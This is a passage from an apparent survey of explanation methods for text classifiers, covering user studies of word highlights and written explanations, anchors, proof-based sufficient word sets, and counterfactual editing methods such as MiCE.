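| Decision boundary (edits that lead to the other label) | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 |
| All four combined | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 |

No explanation clearly helped with text, even though the LIME display listed the five selected words with their weights, which is more information than colours give. However, the true effect of LIME on text could be anywhere from a loss of 9 points to a gain of 11. The difference between LIME's results on text and on tables is also uncertain, at about 10 points, give or take 13. These results make a large benefit for text unlikely, but they don't rule out a modest one.

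Hase and Bansal also asked people to rate how good the explanations were. The ratings didn't predict how much an explanation helped in the counterfactual test. The combined explanation was among the best rated, but it didn't clearly improve people's predictions.

Participants in this study may have had too much to remember, as they reported that it was hard to retain what they had learnt from the examples. In another study, by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people could predict the outputs of a linear model with two features but failed with eight. A text classifier has a vocabulary of thousands of words, so even someone who knew every weight could not do the sum in their head.

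More accurate scores alone may not help people predict a classifier's answers. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 200 people highlighted line charts that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes. The researchers had built the AI's rule themselves, so they could set how much of the highlight covered the stretch that decided the class, at 100, 85, 70 or 55 per cent. Each person saw 20 charts with feedback on the AI's answer, then predicted its answers for 20 more.

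People predicted less accurately when the highlights were 70 or 55 per cent correct than when they were fully correct, but no worse at 55 than at 70. The comparison between 85 and 100 per cent was inconclusive. Even with perfect highlights, only some participants did well above chance, and others predicted accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used. People's ratings of their own understanding tracked their accuracy only when the highlights were fully correct, so a user can't rely on a feeling of understanding to detect a poor explanation. The charts had no familiar meaning, whereas readers of a review have expectations about its words, which could help or mislead them. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that a slightly better score on a deletion test makes any difference to a reader.

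Highlighted words help people with the easier task of guessing the label that a classifier has already given a text. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019), in *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, showed people only the three words or phrases that a method ranked highest and asked them to guess the class of the hidden text. A confident correct guess earned 1 point and a hesitant one 0.5, and wrong guesses lost the same amounts. A guess counted as correct if it matched the classifier's label, even when that label was wrong. Words selected by LIME averaged 0.69 for product reviews and 0.70 for abstracts of scientific papers, against 0.06 and 0.07 for random words. On texts that the classifier had mislabelled, LIME still averaged 0.64, so its words conveyed the classifier's decision and not just the topic of the text. But people who use a classifier can already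 see the label it gives a text, and they lack a way to predict its label for another one.

### Editing a text until the label changes

People may learn a few useful facts about a classifier without being able to weigh them all up to predict a label, so a prediction test can miss what they have learned. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) therefore had people edit texts. Their classifiers separated genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, which people do correctly only about 60 per cent of the time. A linear model that added up a weight for each word was right 87.8 per cent of the time, and BERT was right 89.8 per cent of the time.

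Participants first guessed the classifier's label for a review. They then had three minutes to edit the review to lower the classifier's confidence in that label, and they saw the new output after each edit. They weren't allowed to change the experience the review described. For example, they could replace "My husband and I" with "We", but they couldn't invent an unfriendly member of staff. Some participants saw highlighted words on the 20 training reviews, and the highlights changed as they typed. Nobody saw highlights on the 10 test reviews. One test review followed every two training reviews so that people had less to remember.

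These are the results for the linear model, whose highlights showed its actual word weights:

| | No highlights | Highlights during training |
|---|---|---|
| Labels guessed correctly | 53.1% | 54.5% |
| Labels changed by editing, training reviews | 8.2% | 36.7% |
| Labels changed by editing, test reviews | 15.0% | 16.0% |
| Average fall in confidence, training reviews | 8.0 | 21.3 |
| Average fall in confidence, test reviews | 5.9 | 8.9 |

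While the highlights were on the screen, people's edits to the reviews changed the classifier's label more than four times as often as edits made without them. Most of that advantage disappeared once the highlights were removed. People who had trained with highlights still lowered the classifier's confidence somewhat more, but they changed hardly any more labels. The highlights helped people edit the review in front of them, but people learnt little from them that they could apply to the next one.

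For BERT, highlights from LIME or Integrated Gradients didn't measurably improve people's ability to lower the classifier's confidence on the test reviews. This is a demanding comparison, because everyone, with or without highlights, could test any edit on the classifier, as an earlier section recommended. Over 40 per cent of all edits in the study were on highlighted words, so participants hadn't ignored the highlights.

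A cruder explanation did help with BERT. Arora and colleagues trained a linear model to imitate BERT's outputs, and people who saw its word weights and strongest cue words were significantly better at manipulating BERT. The linear model only adds up word weights, so it can't represent an interaction such as "not bad", and it presumably describes BERT less accurately on many individual reviews than scores computed for those reviews. But it gives a word the same weight in every review, so people could apply what they had learnt from one review to another, whereas a word's LIME or Integrated Gradients score can change between reviews.

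### Taking the classifier's advice

Many users want to find the right answer with the classifier's help, rather than predict the classifier's output. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) ask how much an explanation could improve such decisions. They begin by proving that it can't help an ideal reasoner.

Let *X* be the text, *Ŷ* the classifier's prediction and *Z* the explanation. The ideal reasoner knows how often each combination of text, prediction, explanation and true answer occurs, and always chooses the action with the highest expected payoff. Write *R* for that payoff, given the information in brackets. The proof shows that

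*R*(*X*, *Ŷ*, *Z*) = *R*(*X*, *Ŷ*).

A program computes the explanation *Z* from the input *X* and the prediction *Ŷ*, so the reasoner could compute it too. Any strategy that uses *Z* therefore has an equally good counterpart that uses only *X* and *Ŷ*. The explanation can't lower the payoff either, because the reasoner can ignore it. By the same argument, even the prediction adds nothing if the reasoner has everything the classifier had.

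An explanation can therefore help real people decide only by helping them use information already on the screen. For example, a highlight might draw attention to a sentence that a tired moderator would have skipped.

The proof assumes an ideal reasoner who knows the whole system in advance, so it doesn't rule out that explanations can help people learn about a classifier. For example, someone who doesn't know whether they are using the toy classifier *f* or *g* can find out from the deletion scores for "not bad", but not from the review and its label.

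Guo and colleagues then reanalyse two experiments in which an AI helped people classify texts. In the first, by Lai and Tan, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. LIME highlights raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points (95% interval 7 to 13), and highlights on randomly chosen words raised it by 7 points (95% interval 3 to 10). If the two conditions were otherwise alike, most of the benefit did not depend on which words LIME selected. In the second experiment, people judged the sentiment of book and beer reviews. Four kinds of explanation, including some written by experts, changed their accuracy by between −2 and +1 percentage points.

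The tasks differ in how well people do without explanations. Their judgements about deception were only slightly better than a guess based on how common deceptive reviews were. For sentiment, the explanations added almost no information to people's own judgements. Guo and colleagues suggest testing people without explanations first, to see whether an explanation could add anything.

Another possible reason for the gain on deception is that coloured words made the classifier's advice look well founded, so people followed it more often. This can make people more accurate even if they understand nothing about the classifier, and random colours could produce the effect as easily as correct ones. If, for example, people are right 60 per cent of the time, the classifier is right 90 per cent of the time, and people follow its advice on half the texts without thinking, they will be right 75 per cent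 of the time overall. If coloured words lead them to follow it on 70 per cent of texts, their accuracy rises to 81 per cent, but their error rate on the texts that the classifier gets wrong also rises, from 70 to 82 per cent.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues, who ran the sentiment experiment, looked for this kind of over-reliance in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021). They chose tasks on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that people couldn't become more accurate just by following it. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. Baer and colleagues cite similar findings, but also some studies in which explanations reduced over-reliance.

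Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni asked people to judge the class of product reviews that the classifier was unsure about. People saw the predicted label, the probabilities and the top three words or phrases for and against, but not the review itself. They mostly followed the label, as they had little else to go on. Scores for the true class ranged from 0.47 to 0.60 when the classifier was right and from −0.40 to −0.55 when it was wrong, and random words did about as well as any explanation method. A moderator who reads only the highlights to save time would have similarly little information.

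The broadest evidence is *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of experiments on many kinds of decision. Guo and colleagues describe it as covering 370 studies, about half of which provided explanations, and report that the explanations didn't significantly improve decisions. But 370 is the number of effect sizes, which came from 106 experiments. Several effect sizes can come from the same participants or design, so this is weaker evidence than 370 independent studies would be. The meta-analysis also covers explanations of every kind, so it can't settle whether highlights help with text.

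### What readers take a highlight to mean

Some of the loss occurs because readers misperceive the highlighting. Schuff and colleagues' experiment with randomly coloured reviews had already shown that a word's length affects how important it seems. In a 2023 follow-up, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues found that the colours of neighbouring words also matter. Their effect depended on whether the neighbour was to the left or right and whether the two words formed a phrase.

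So in "not bad", the colour of "not" may affect the score a reader perceives for "bad". If the two words interact in the classifier, the perceived score might even be more accurate than the displayed one, but the reader can't tell whether it is. To show the effect of a phrase, it would be safer to compute a score for the whole phrase than to rely on readers to combine two colours correctly.

Readers also judge the amount and shape of the highlighting. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni found that when two explanations made about equally good sense, people preferred the one with more highlighted text. Some participants marked down a highlight that ran from the end of one sentence into the start of the next. Neither preference is related to whether the scores describe the classifier correctly.

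### Written explanations

Written explanations avoid some of these problems, and people like them. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, 166 online shoppers compared written explanations with word highlights for six product reviews. On a scale from −2 (highlights much better) to +2 (written explanations much better), ratings averaged 1.33 for satisfaction, 1.31 for understandability, 1.22 for trust, 1.20 for support in making a decision, 1.04 for persuasiveness and 0.83 for mental effort.

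We can learn very little about any classifier from these numbers. The highlights came from one fake-review classifier, and the sentences came from ChatGPT 5.0, which had classified each review itself. The prompt for the sentences was based on cues that ten shoppers said in interviews they used to spot fakes. The researchers then used a second prompt to make the sentences easy to understand, trustworthy and actionable. They say they didn't aim to reproduce a classifier's internal logic. Yet one of the statements participants judged was that the explanation made the AI's decision process more transparent, which they had no way to check.

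The six ratings also overlap so much that they hardly measure different things. The estimated correlation was 0.99 between satisfaction and understandability, and 0.96 between trust and decision support. The researchers attribute this partly to a halo effect. A general preference for one format would explain most of the results. The layout may have contributed to that preference, since the highlighted review in the published example lacks capitals and punctuation.

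The written explanation in the same example is that a toy review is fake because the buyer mentions a Christmas present for a daughter and later a birthday present for a son. A reader can confirm that the review mentions both, but testing whether the contradiction affected the classification would require removing one of the presents and classifying the review again. The participants rated how convincing the reason was but were not asked to predict the result of such a change.

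Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 participants to predict GPT-4's answers to yes/no questions that require some general knowledge, which isn't text classification in the usual sense. Participants saw a question, the model's answer and a follow-up question, and predicted the model's answer to the follow-up. They then saw the model's own explanation of its first answer and predicted again.

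Participants' average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Their accuracy rose from 0.614 to 0.634, or about 14 more correct predictions out of 700. They were seeing each question for the second time, which could have raised both figures even without an explanation. Hong and Roth acknowledge that the study is too small to measure slight effects reliably.

The results varied with the type of follow-up question. Accuracy rose from 0.76 to 0.82 when the follow-up added background facts, but fell from 0.56 to 0.54 when GPT-3.5 wrote the follow-up. For questions that reversed an assumption, such as replacing a king of France with a president, accuracy rose from 0.36 to 0.40, still below the 0.50 expected from a coin toss.

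Participants' comments suggest that they did well when an explanation stated a criterion they could apply to the follow-up, such as whether a free school lunch programme exists, and badly when it was persuasive but irrelevant. For example, one explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs. A participant concluded from it that the model would call police officers dangerous, and changed a correct prediction to a wrong one.

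Hong and Roth ran the same test with language models in place of people. The explanations raised a weaker model's accuracy by about 0.30 on average and a stronger one's by about 0.15. On the questions that people also answered, the model judge's predictions matched the participants' only about 60 per cent of the time, so a language model is a poor substitute for human readers in this kind of study. The same caution applies to the figures from Mayne and colleagues in the first section, because their guessers were also models.

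A fair comparison of highlighted words and written explanations would give the same information about the same model in both forms, and none of this evidence does that. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally (2026)* moves in that direction by putting importance scores into words and comparing them with models' own rationales. It tests whether each helps predict the model's behaviour on altered inputs.

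### Finding and repairing a bad classifier

A developer can use rough scores if they point to real errors. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni tested whether highlights help people identify the worse of two classifiers. People saw the same text twice, once with each classifier's highlights, and chose the one that seemed more reasonable. Both classifiers had given the text the same label, so people could tell them apart only by the highlights. The scoring was the same as before, with 0 for no preference.

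For product reviews, the worse network had stopped training after one pass through the data. The methods' average scores ranged from −0.07 to 0.07, and none did significantly better than random highlights. For scientific abstracts, the worse network had been trained on only one narrow branch of each field, so its computer science examples were all about language processing. When both networks were right, phrase highlights from two propagation methods, layer-wise relevance propagation and DeepLIFT, scored 0.24 and 0.22, compared with −0.05 and −0.16 for random highlights. When both networks were wrong, no method clearly helped.

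Clear vocabulary probably explains part of this difference. A few technical terms can identify a physics paper, whereas a product review often mixes praise and complaints that a classifier has to weigh. But the two tests also used different kinds of flaw and different participants. Crowdworkers judged the reviews, and people with training in science or engineering judged the abstracts.

That training could help with a single text. In the task with uncertain predictions, the classifier leaned towards physics for one abstract, with a probability of 0.48 against 0.07 for computer science. The highlighted evidence for physics included "derive policy gradients", a phrase from machine learning. Because the participant recognised the phrase, they could see that it was a bad reason to predict physics, and they confidently chose computer science, which was correct.

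People can also use highlights to improve a classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues had people pick out irrelevant words from LIME explanations, then removed those words from the training texts and retrained the classifier, which improved it. In *FIND* (2020), Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni built a program that shows a word cloud for each of a network's internal features, made from the phrases in the training texts that activate it. Like the linear imitation of BERT, a word cloud summarises many texts. People switch off the features that look irrelevant, and the program retrains the last layer. This improved classifiers whose training data were biased or differed from the texts they later had to classify. In both studies, the researchers measured the repaired classifier's performance, so the highlights only had to lead people to a repair that worked.

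That measurement is essential because people are bad at noticing whether their corrections have worked. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) let people give feedback to a simulated text classifier, in some conditions by correcting its list of the words most relevant to a text's topic. The classifier's accuracy never changed, but participants in every condition thought it was improving, including those who had given only basic feedback. In a matching experiment with objects in photographs, the system's accuracy was also constant, but participants in every condition thought it was getting worse. A developer who has removed a suspicious word should therefore compare the old and new classifiers on labelled texts that neither has seen.

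## Can an explanation say which words are enough for the decision?

A set of words is sufficient if the classifier's label stays the same however the other words vary within a stated range. A claim that a set is sufficient therefore covers many texts, and it is false if even one text that keeps those words and varies the others within the range gets a different label. The sufficiency score in deletion tests supports a weaker claim, because it comes from only one altered text, in which all the other words are missing.

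Sufficient sets distinguish the toy classifiers *f* and *g*, which have the same Shapley values for the review "not bad". Suppose the range is deletion, so each word outside the set may be kept or deleted. Then "not" alone is sufficient for the positive label under *g*, while a sufficient set under *f* must contain both words.

A word is necessary if removing it changes the label. Both words of "not bad" are necessary under *f*. The earlier classifier, however, needs only "superb" or "charming" to give a positive label. In a review with both words, each is sufficient and neither is necessary, so their deletion scores are 0.

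Even in the toy vocabulary, the answer can depend on the stated range. *f* labels the one-word review "bad" negative. If words may only be deleted, no word is needed to keep that label, because the empty review is negative too. If words may also be added, "bad" isn't sufficient, because adding "not" makes the review positive. The absence of "not" is what guarantees the negative label.

### Anchors

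Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, relaxed the claim so that a program could look for such sets in any classifier. They had earlier developed LIME and were worried about how people apply its scores to new texts. In "This movie is not bad", LIME gives "not" a positive weight, and a reader might assume that "not" also counts as positive in a review that contains "not good". An anchor is a rule, such as "if the text contains 'not' and 'bad', the classifier predicts positive", and this rule applies only to texts that contain both words.

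A rule *A* for a text *x* must have a high enough precision:

precision(*A*) = P(*z* gets the same label as *x*, given that *z* contains every word in *A*) ≥ *τ*

Here *z* is a randomly altered copy of *x*, and Ribeiro and colleagues set *τ* to 0.95. Coverage is the probability that the rule applies to an altered copy drawn without requiring the rule to apply. Among rules that are precise enough, the one with the highest coverage is best because it applies to more texts.

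The simplest version of the search starts with an empty rule, which applies to every text, and tries adding each word. It estimates each candidate's precision by running the classifier on altered copies of the text. To save runs, it concentrates on two candidates at a time, the one with the best estimate and another that could still turn out to be better. When the best candidate is clearly ahead, the program keeps it and checks whether its precision reaches *τ*. If not, it adds another word. Because these are estimates, the search guarantees a precision of at least *τ* with a probability of at least 1 − *δ*, where the user chooses *δ*. The search can need many runs, and *MAnchors* (2025) tries to speed it up by reusing earlier rules.

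Ribeiro and colleagues used anchors to explain a system that answers questions about pictures. It answered "dog" to "What animal is featured in this picture?", and the anchor was the single word "What". The system also answered "dog" to "What toenail is paired in this flowchart?" Highlighting "What" would not have shown that the rest of the question hardly mattered.

In their user study, people who saw anchors predicted a model's behaviour on new cases with less effort and higher precision than people who saw linear explanations or none. Precision was the share of correct answers among the cases people felt able to predict. People can therefore score well by answering only when an anchor applies, so the score doesn't show how well they would predict the other cases. When Hase and Bansal later required an answer for every text, anchors didn't clearly improve predictions on film reviews.

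### Where the replacement words come from

An anchor's precision holds only for the distribution that produced the altered copies. Ribeiro and colleagues replaced words with others of the same part of speech, choosing similar words more often. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023), in *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers*, point out that the official program by default replaces each word outside the anchor, with probability one half, by a marker for an unknown word. A precision of 0.97 from this program therefore applies to texts with many words masked, and it has the same problems with unfamiliar inputs as deletion tests.

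A rule's precision can depend heavily on how the program makes its copies, as the toy classifiers show. If the program deletes each word outside the rule half the time, "not" has a precision of 0.5 under *f* and 1 under *g*. Suppose the program instead draws its copies from real reviews, half of which are "not bad" while the other half contain neither word. Every review with either word is then "not bad", so both words have a precision of 1 under both classifiers, even though *g* ignores "bad". The rule "if the review contains 'bad', *g* predicts positive" is true of these reviews only because the people who wrote them always used "bad" with "not".

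A threshold of 0.95 also means that a single counterexample does not refute an anchor. If a 20-word review has a two-word anchor, the other 18 words can be kept or removed in 262,144 ways, and about 13,000 of the resulting copies could get the other label without breaking the rule. A tester therefore has to count failures among texts from the same distribution. If 15 out of 100 such texts get the other label, the tester can reject a claimed precision of 0.95, because a rule with that precision would fail at least 15 times in fewer than one in a thousand such tests.

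Lopardo and colleagues checked whether the method gives sensible results on linear classifiers, where the right answer is known. They proved that an idealised version includes only words that push towards the predicted label, starting with the strongest. But when a classifier's confidence in its label is very high, many sets of words qualify as anchors and the actual program picks one at random, so two runs on the same review can produce different anchors.

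### Switching off parts of a convolutional network

A method can also use the network's internals to find sufficient words. *Simplifying the explanation of deep neural networks with sufficient and necessary feature-sets* (Jiechieu Kameni and Tsopze, 2020) does this for one-dimensional convolutional networks, an older and simpler design than BERT. The filters in such a network slide along the text and respond to short phrases, here of one to three words. Each filter passes on only its strongest response, so it effectively selects one phrase. The remaining layers turn these responses into a label.

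The method first scores the selected phrases with a form of layer-wise relevance propagation. It then switches off the filters behind the phrases that support the label, starting with the weakest phrase, until the label changes. The supporting phrases that must stay on to keep the label form the sufficient set. Phrases that count against the label stay on throughout, because Jiechieu Kameni and Tsopze think it would be too easy to keep the label without them. A phrase is necessary if switching off only its filters changes the label.

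"Necessary" is thus a claim about the network's filters. Deleting the phrase from the text can have a different result, because each filter then responds to its next-best phrase, which may keep the label the same. When the program switches a filter off instead, no other phrase can activate it.

Jiechieu Kameni and Tsopze give examples of how much shorter the explanations become, but no average. For the question "How tall is the building?", "how tall" is enough for the network to predict that the answer is a number, and no phrase is necessary. In "When did Hawaii become a state?", "when did" is both sufficient and necessary.

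In their most useful example, a sentiment classifier correctly labelled "Not frightening in the least and barely comprehensible" negative, and the sufficient set was the word "not". The researchers then wrote favourable variations, including "Not bad and very comprehensible". The classifier labelled the three that contained "not" negative. When the researchers removed "not" from one of them, the label became positive. The sufficient set suggested a specific fault, which these few runs confirmed, but it didn't guarantee the results because it covered only changes to the filters on the original sentence.

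### Sets with a proof

Sampling can miss a rare exception no matter how many copies the program draws, but a proof can rule out exceptions if someone can write the classifier as mathematical constraints. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018) produced such proofs for small neural networks in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*. Their abductive explanations are the minimal sufficient sets later used in the logical critique of Shapley values to decide which features are relevant.

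Each unit in these networks computes a weighted sum and outputs that sum if it is positive or 0 otherwise. The program adds a yes/no variable for each unit to record which case holds, and within each case the unit follows a linear equation. A general-purpose solver then looks for an input that agrees with the original on the chosen features but gets a different label. Any such input is a counterexample, and if the solver proves that none exists, the chosen features are sufficient.

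To find a minimal sufficient set, the program starts with all the features fixed, which is trivially sufficient. It then frees each feature in turn and uses the solver to look for a counterexample, an input that changes the decision while the fixed features stay the same. If the solver finds one, the program fixes the feature again, and otherwise the feature stays free. Removing any feature from the final set would make it insufficient, although a different sufficient set might be smaller.

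Finding the smallest set takes more work. The set must include at least one of the features changed in each counterexample. The program keeps a list of the counterexamples found so far, picks the smallest set that meets this requirement for all of them, and tests it. If the test produces a new counterexample, the program adds it to the list and tries again. In the worst case, the number of solver calls grows exponentially with the number of features.

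Ignatiev and colleagues tested networks with one hidden layer of 10 to 20 units. On tables with 9 to 32 features, the better of their two solvers usually found a minimal set in under a second. These sets contained 60.5 per cent of the features on average across datasets. On 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, finding a minimal set took 53 seconds on average, and the set contained about 64 per cent of the pixels. The program found no smallest set for these images within an hour.

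### Limiting the replacements to nearby words

Allowing features to take any value is usually too strict a requirement for text, because the set then has to include almost every word. La Malfa, Zbrzezny and colleagues (2021) found in *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models* that even small changes can have this effect. When each word's vector could move by a distance of only 0.1, the smallest sufficient set for the review "the gorgeously elaborate continuation of the lord of the rings" was the whole review.

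They therefore mostly used a different range. For each word, the program finds the *k* words with the nearest vectors and draws the smallest box that contains those vectors. A set *E* of words is robust if

label(*x*′) = label(*x*) for every *x*′ that keeps the vectors of the words in *E* and takes each other word's vector from its box.

The program looks for the robust set with the lowest total penalty. If every word has the same penalty, this is the shortest robust set. With 15 choices for each of 20 free words, there are about 3 × 10²³ texts, far too many to run individually, but a proof covers them all at once.

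The boxes also contain vectors that belong to no word. Suppose vectors had two dimensions and the neighbours were at (1, 2) and (3, 5). The box would contain (3, 2) even if no word had that vector. A proof for the whole box holds for the real neighbours, but a failure somewhere in the box may not correspond to any real text.

La Malfa and colleagues tested this on film reviews and tweets with fully connected and convolutional networks. The networks had up to 20,000 parameters, read at most 100 words and represented each word by five numbers. For the usually faster of two algorithms, the reported running times were up to about 16 seconds when vectors could move by 0.01, up to about 6 minutes at 0.05, and from under a second to about 85 minutes at 0.1. Some searches did not finish within two hours until the researchers added a step that quickly generates counterexamples.

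They also tested whether anchors were robust, using boxes around 15 neighbours for the fully connected networks and 25 for the convolutional ones:

| Network | Texts | Average precision of the anchors | Share of anchors that were robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Film-review sentences | 0.996 | 12.5% |
| Fully connected | Tweets | 0.975 | 7.5% |
| Convolutional | Film-review sentences | 0.995 | 0% |
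| Convolutional | Tweets | 0.971 | 5.4% |

The two columns are consistent because a single exception makes an anchor fail the second test, even if only 0.4 per cent of the altered texts get another label. Some of the failures may occur at vectors that don't correspond to any word, so the share of anchors that withstand real word replacements could be higher. With about 40 texts in each collection, 12.5 per cent is about five anchors. La Malfa and colleagues acknowledge that the anchors method doesn't guarantee robustness. Their program can repair an anchor by adding the fewest words that make it robust.

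The same method can also check for bias. The user names words that shouldn't matter, such as a director's name, and the program searches for a robust set without them. If none exists, the label depends on those words. In the sentence "Whether or not you are enlightened by any of Derrida", every robust set had to include "Derrida". This amounts to showing that changing the name alone can change the label, so a developer with a short list of real names could test for this by swapping them in.

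The guarantee is limited by the word vectors, which La Malfa and colleagues learned from the sentiment task. This training brings words with the same sentiment closer together, so the neighbours of "charming" are likely to be other words of praise. A proven set may leave out "charming" because replacing it with any neighbour would keep the review positive, even though replacing it with "dull" would turn the review negative. The proof is correct, but a reader who sees only the set might think the proof covers "dull" too.

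### From small networks to transformers

BERT has about 5,500 times as many parameters as the largest networks that La Malfa and colleagues explained, and it represents each token with several hundred numbers instead of five. BERT and the newer language models are transformers, which are built around attention. Attention multiplies quantities that all depend on the text, and these products are harder to express as linear constraints than the simple units above.

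Finding a sufficient set is also harder than completing a single proof, because the program needs a new proof for each word it tries to leave out. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) searches one feature at a time in this way and tries to make the proofs easier by using simplified versions of the network. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) also aims to reduce the computation needed. In *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) address how to verify transformers, the step that such a search would have to repeat.

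*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) checks claims about circuits, which are parts of a transformer that carry out a particular task, on a declared set of inputs. It does not aim to verify arbitrary language models. For example, one claim is that a short symbolic rule matches the circuit on every input in the set, and a solver either confirms this or returns a counterexample. The rule is a fully testable explanation, but it describes part of the network and doesn't by itself tell a user which words are enough for a label. For a text classifier the size of BERT, a developer will probably have to rely on sampling for now.

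One compromise gives up certainty but still calculates the probability exactly. In *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations*, Izza, Huang and colleagues (2022) look for sets that keep the label with a probability above a chosen threshold. These sets are smaller than fully sufficient ones, and the researchers can compute them quickly for decision trees, naive Bayes classifiers and some similar models. For classifiers in general, finding such a set is harder than finding a fully sufficient one, because the program has to count the exceptions rather than check whether any exist.

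### More than one minimal set

A decision can have many minimal sufficient sets, and the choice among them can be arbitrary. On images of digits, Ignatiev and colleagues' program tried to free pixels in order from the top left corner to the bottom right, so it tended to keep pixels at the bottom. These gave no sensible hint of why the image was a 1 or a 3. Starting with pixels far from the centre gave a different set with an equally valid proof. Working through a text from the first word to the last would similarly tend to keep the later words.

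Restricting the range to realistic texts can make the problem worse. *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* (Cooper and Amgoud, 2024) describes a hypothetical classifier that uses one yes/no feature and ignores the rest. In the example's data, that feature is "yes" exactly when at least about half of the others are. If there are 20 other features and all are "yes", any 10 of them are sufficient for the label. This gives 184,756 minimal sufficient sets made up entirely of features the classifier ignores, and one more that contains the feature it uses.

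Their remedy is to prefer sets with greater coverage. The feature that the classifier uses covers every realistic input that any of the other sets covers, so the program can discard those sets. This also helps with some texts, but not with the reviews that contain either "not bad" or neither word. "Not" and "bad" cover exactly the same reviews in that case, so coverage can't show which of them *g* uses. Comparing coverage also makes the search considerably harder. Just checking whether one set is sufficient is already co-NP-complete, so no known algorithm does it quickly in every case.

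An explanation that shows only one of several sufficient sets may mislead someone who contests a decision. Suppose a classifier flags a post that contains both "idiot" and "moron", and either word is enough for the label. The explanation shows only "idiot", so the writer removes it, and the classifier flags the post again. The explanation was correct, but it omitted "moron", which the writer also had to change. To change the label within the stated range, an edit has to alter at least one word in every sufficient set, including those the explanation doesn't show.

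## Can an explanation say which change to the text would change the decision?

A counterfactual edit is a change to a text that changes the classifier's label. It shows the writer of a flagged post what to change to avoid the flag. If a post contains both "idiot" and "moron", and either insult is enough for the flag, deleting both is a counterfactual edit but deleting only "idiot" isn't.

The words in "not bad" have the same Shapley values under the toy classifiers *f* and *g*, and the value of "bad" is 0. Deleting "not" changes the decision under both classifiers, but deleting "bad" changes it only under *f*.

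### Valid, small and fluent

Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, define the ideal edit of a text *x* as the text *x*′ with the smallest distance *d*(*x*, *x*′) from *x* among all texts with a different label. This definition gives two criteria for judging real edits: validity (whether the label changes) and minimality (how little the text changes). Researchers usually judge fluency as well.

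An edit is valid if the label changes. For a collection of *N* texts,

flip rate = (number of edits with label(*x*′) ≠ label(*x*)) / *N*.

When a classifier has more than two labels, a user often has a particular alternative in mind, such as "business" for an article labelled "sport". The edited text *x*′ must then meet a stricter condition, label(*x*′) = target, and an edit that changes the label to "world news" fails it.

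Minimality requires a measure of distance. One choice is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of word insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other, divided by the number of words in the original. Deleting "bad" from "not bad" gives 1/2. Another choice compares meanings. A language model turns each text into a vector *e*, and the similarity is

*e*(*x*) · *e*(*x*′) / (‖*e*(*x*)‖ ‖*e*(*x*′)‖),

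which is 1 for vectors that point the same way. The two measures can disagree, since a paraphrase may replace most of the words and keep the meaning.

Fluency guards against the main objection to deletion tests, that a prediction may change only because the text has become strange. A common measure is perplexity,

exp(−(1/*n*) Σ log *p*(*t*ᵢ given the tokens before it)),

where *p* is the probability that a language model gives to each of the *n* tokens. Predictable text has a low perplexity.

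### How MiCE finds an edit

*Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)* (Ross, Marasović and Peters, 2020) presents a program that searches for edits that change a classifier's decision. The classifier stays fixed while a second network, the editor, rewrites parts of the text. The editor is a version of T5, a language model that can fill gaps in text.

The program first trains the editor. It scores every token in each training text by the norm of the gradient of the label's logit, hides the 20 to 55 per cent of tokens with the highest scores, and writes the label in front of the text. The editor is trained to restore the hidden words, which teaches it which words tend to go with which label in a given context.

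To explain a positive review, the program again hides the highest-scoring tokens, but now it writes "negative" in front. The editor generates 15 ways to fill the gaps, and the classifier labels each result. The program uses a binary search to look for the smallest share of tokens it must hide to change the label, trying four shares of up to 55 per cent. If no version succeeds, the program edits the three most promising ones again, for at most three rounds.

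The importance scores only determine where the program edits. The classifier's output for the edited text determines whether an edit works, so a misleading score slows the search or leads to a larger edit, but it can't make an invalid edit look valid.

Ross and colleagues tested MiCE on RoBERTa classifiers for film reviews and newsgroup posts and on a model that answers multiple-choice questions about a passage. The flip rates were 100, 99.2 and 91.5 per cent respectively, and the edits changed an average of 17, 26 and 33 per cent of the words. When the researchers hid random tokens instead of high-scoring ones, the film-review edits grew from 17 to 26 per cent of the words, and the flip rate for the questions fell from 91.5 to 79.9 per cent. They describe this comparison as a change to the editor's training, so it shows that gradients help to train an editor but is less informative about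 whether they help to choose where to edit a particular review.

The edited texts were about as predictable to a language model as the originals, but this is only weak evidence that they make sense. In one newsgroup post about stadiums, for example, the edit changed the New York Giants to the New York "Atheists".

Another edit changed the rating at the end of a film review from "7/10" to "4/10". This was enough to make the label negative, although the review praised the acting and the characters throughout. Ross and colleagues then took the 902 edits that had changed at most 5 per cent of a review and counted which words the editing program removed or inserted unusually often. The words removed included "4/10" and "horrible" in edits towards "positive", and "10/10", "8/10" and "7/10" in edits towards "negative". This suggests that the classifier relies heavily on ratings when a review contains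 one. The count doesn't prove it, because the editing program has learnt from the same reviews that low ratings go with bad films, and may insert them whether or not they affect the classifier's decision. Changing only the rating in every review that has one would show how much the classifier relies on it.

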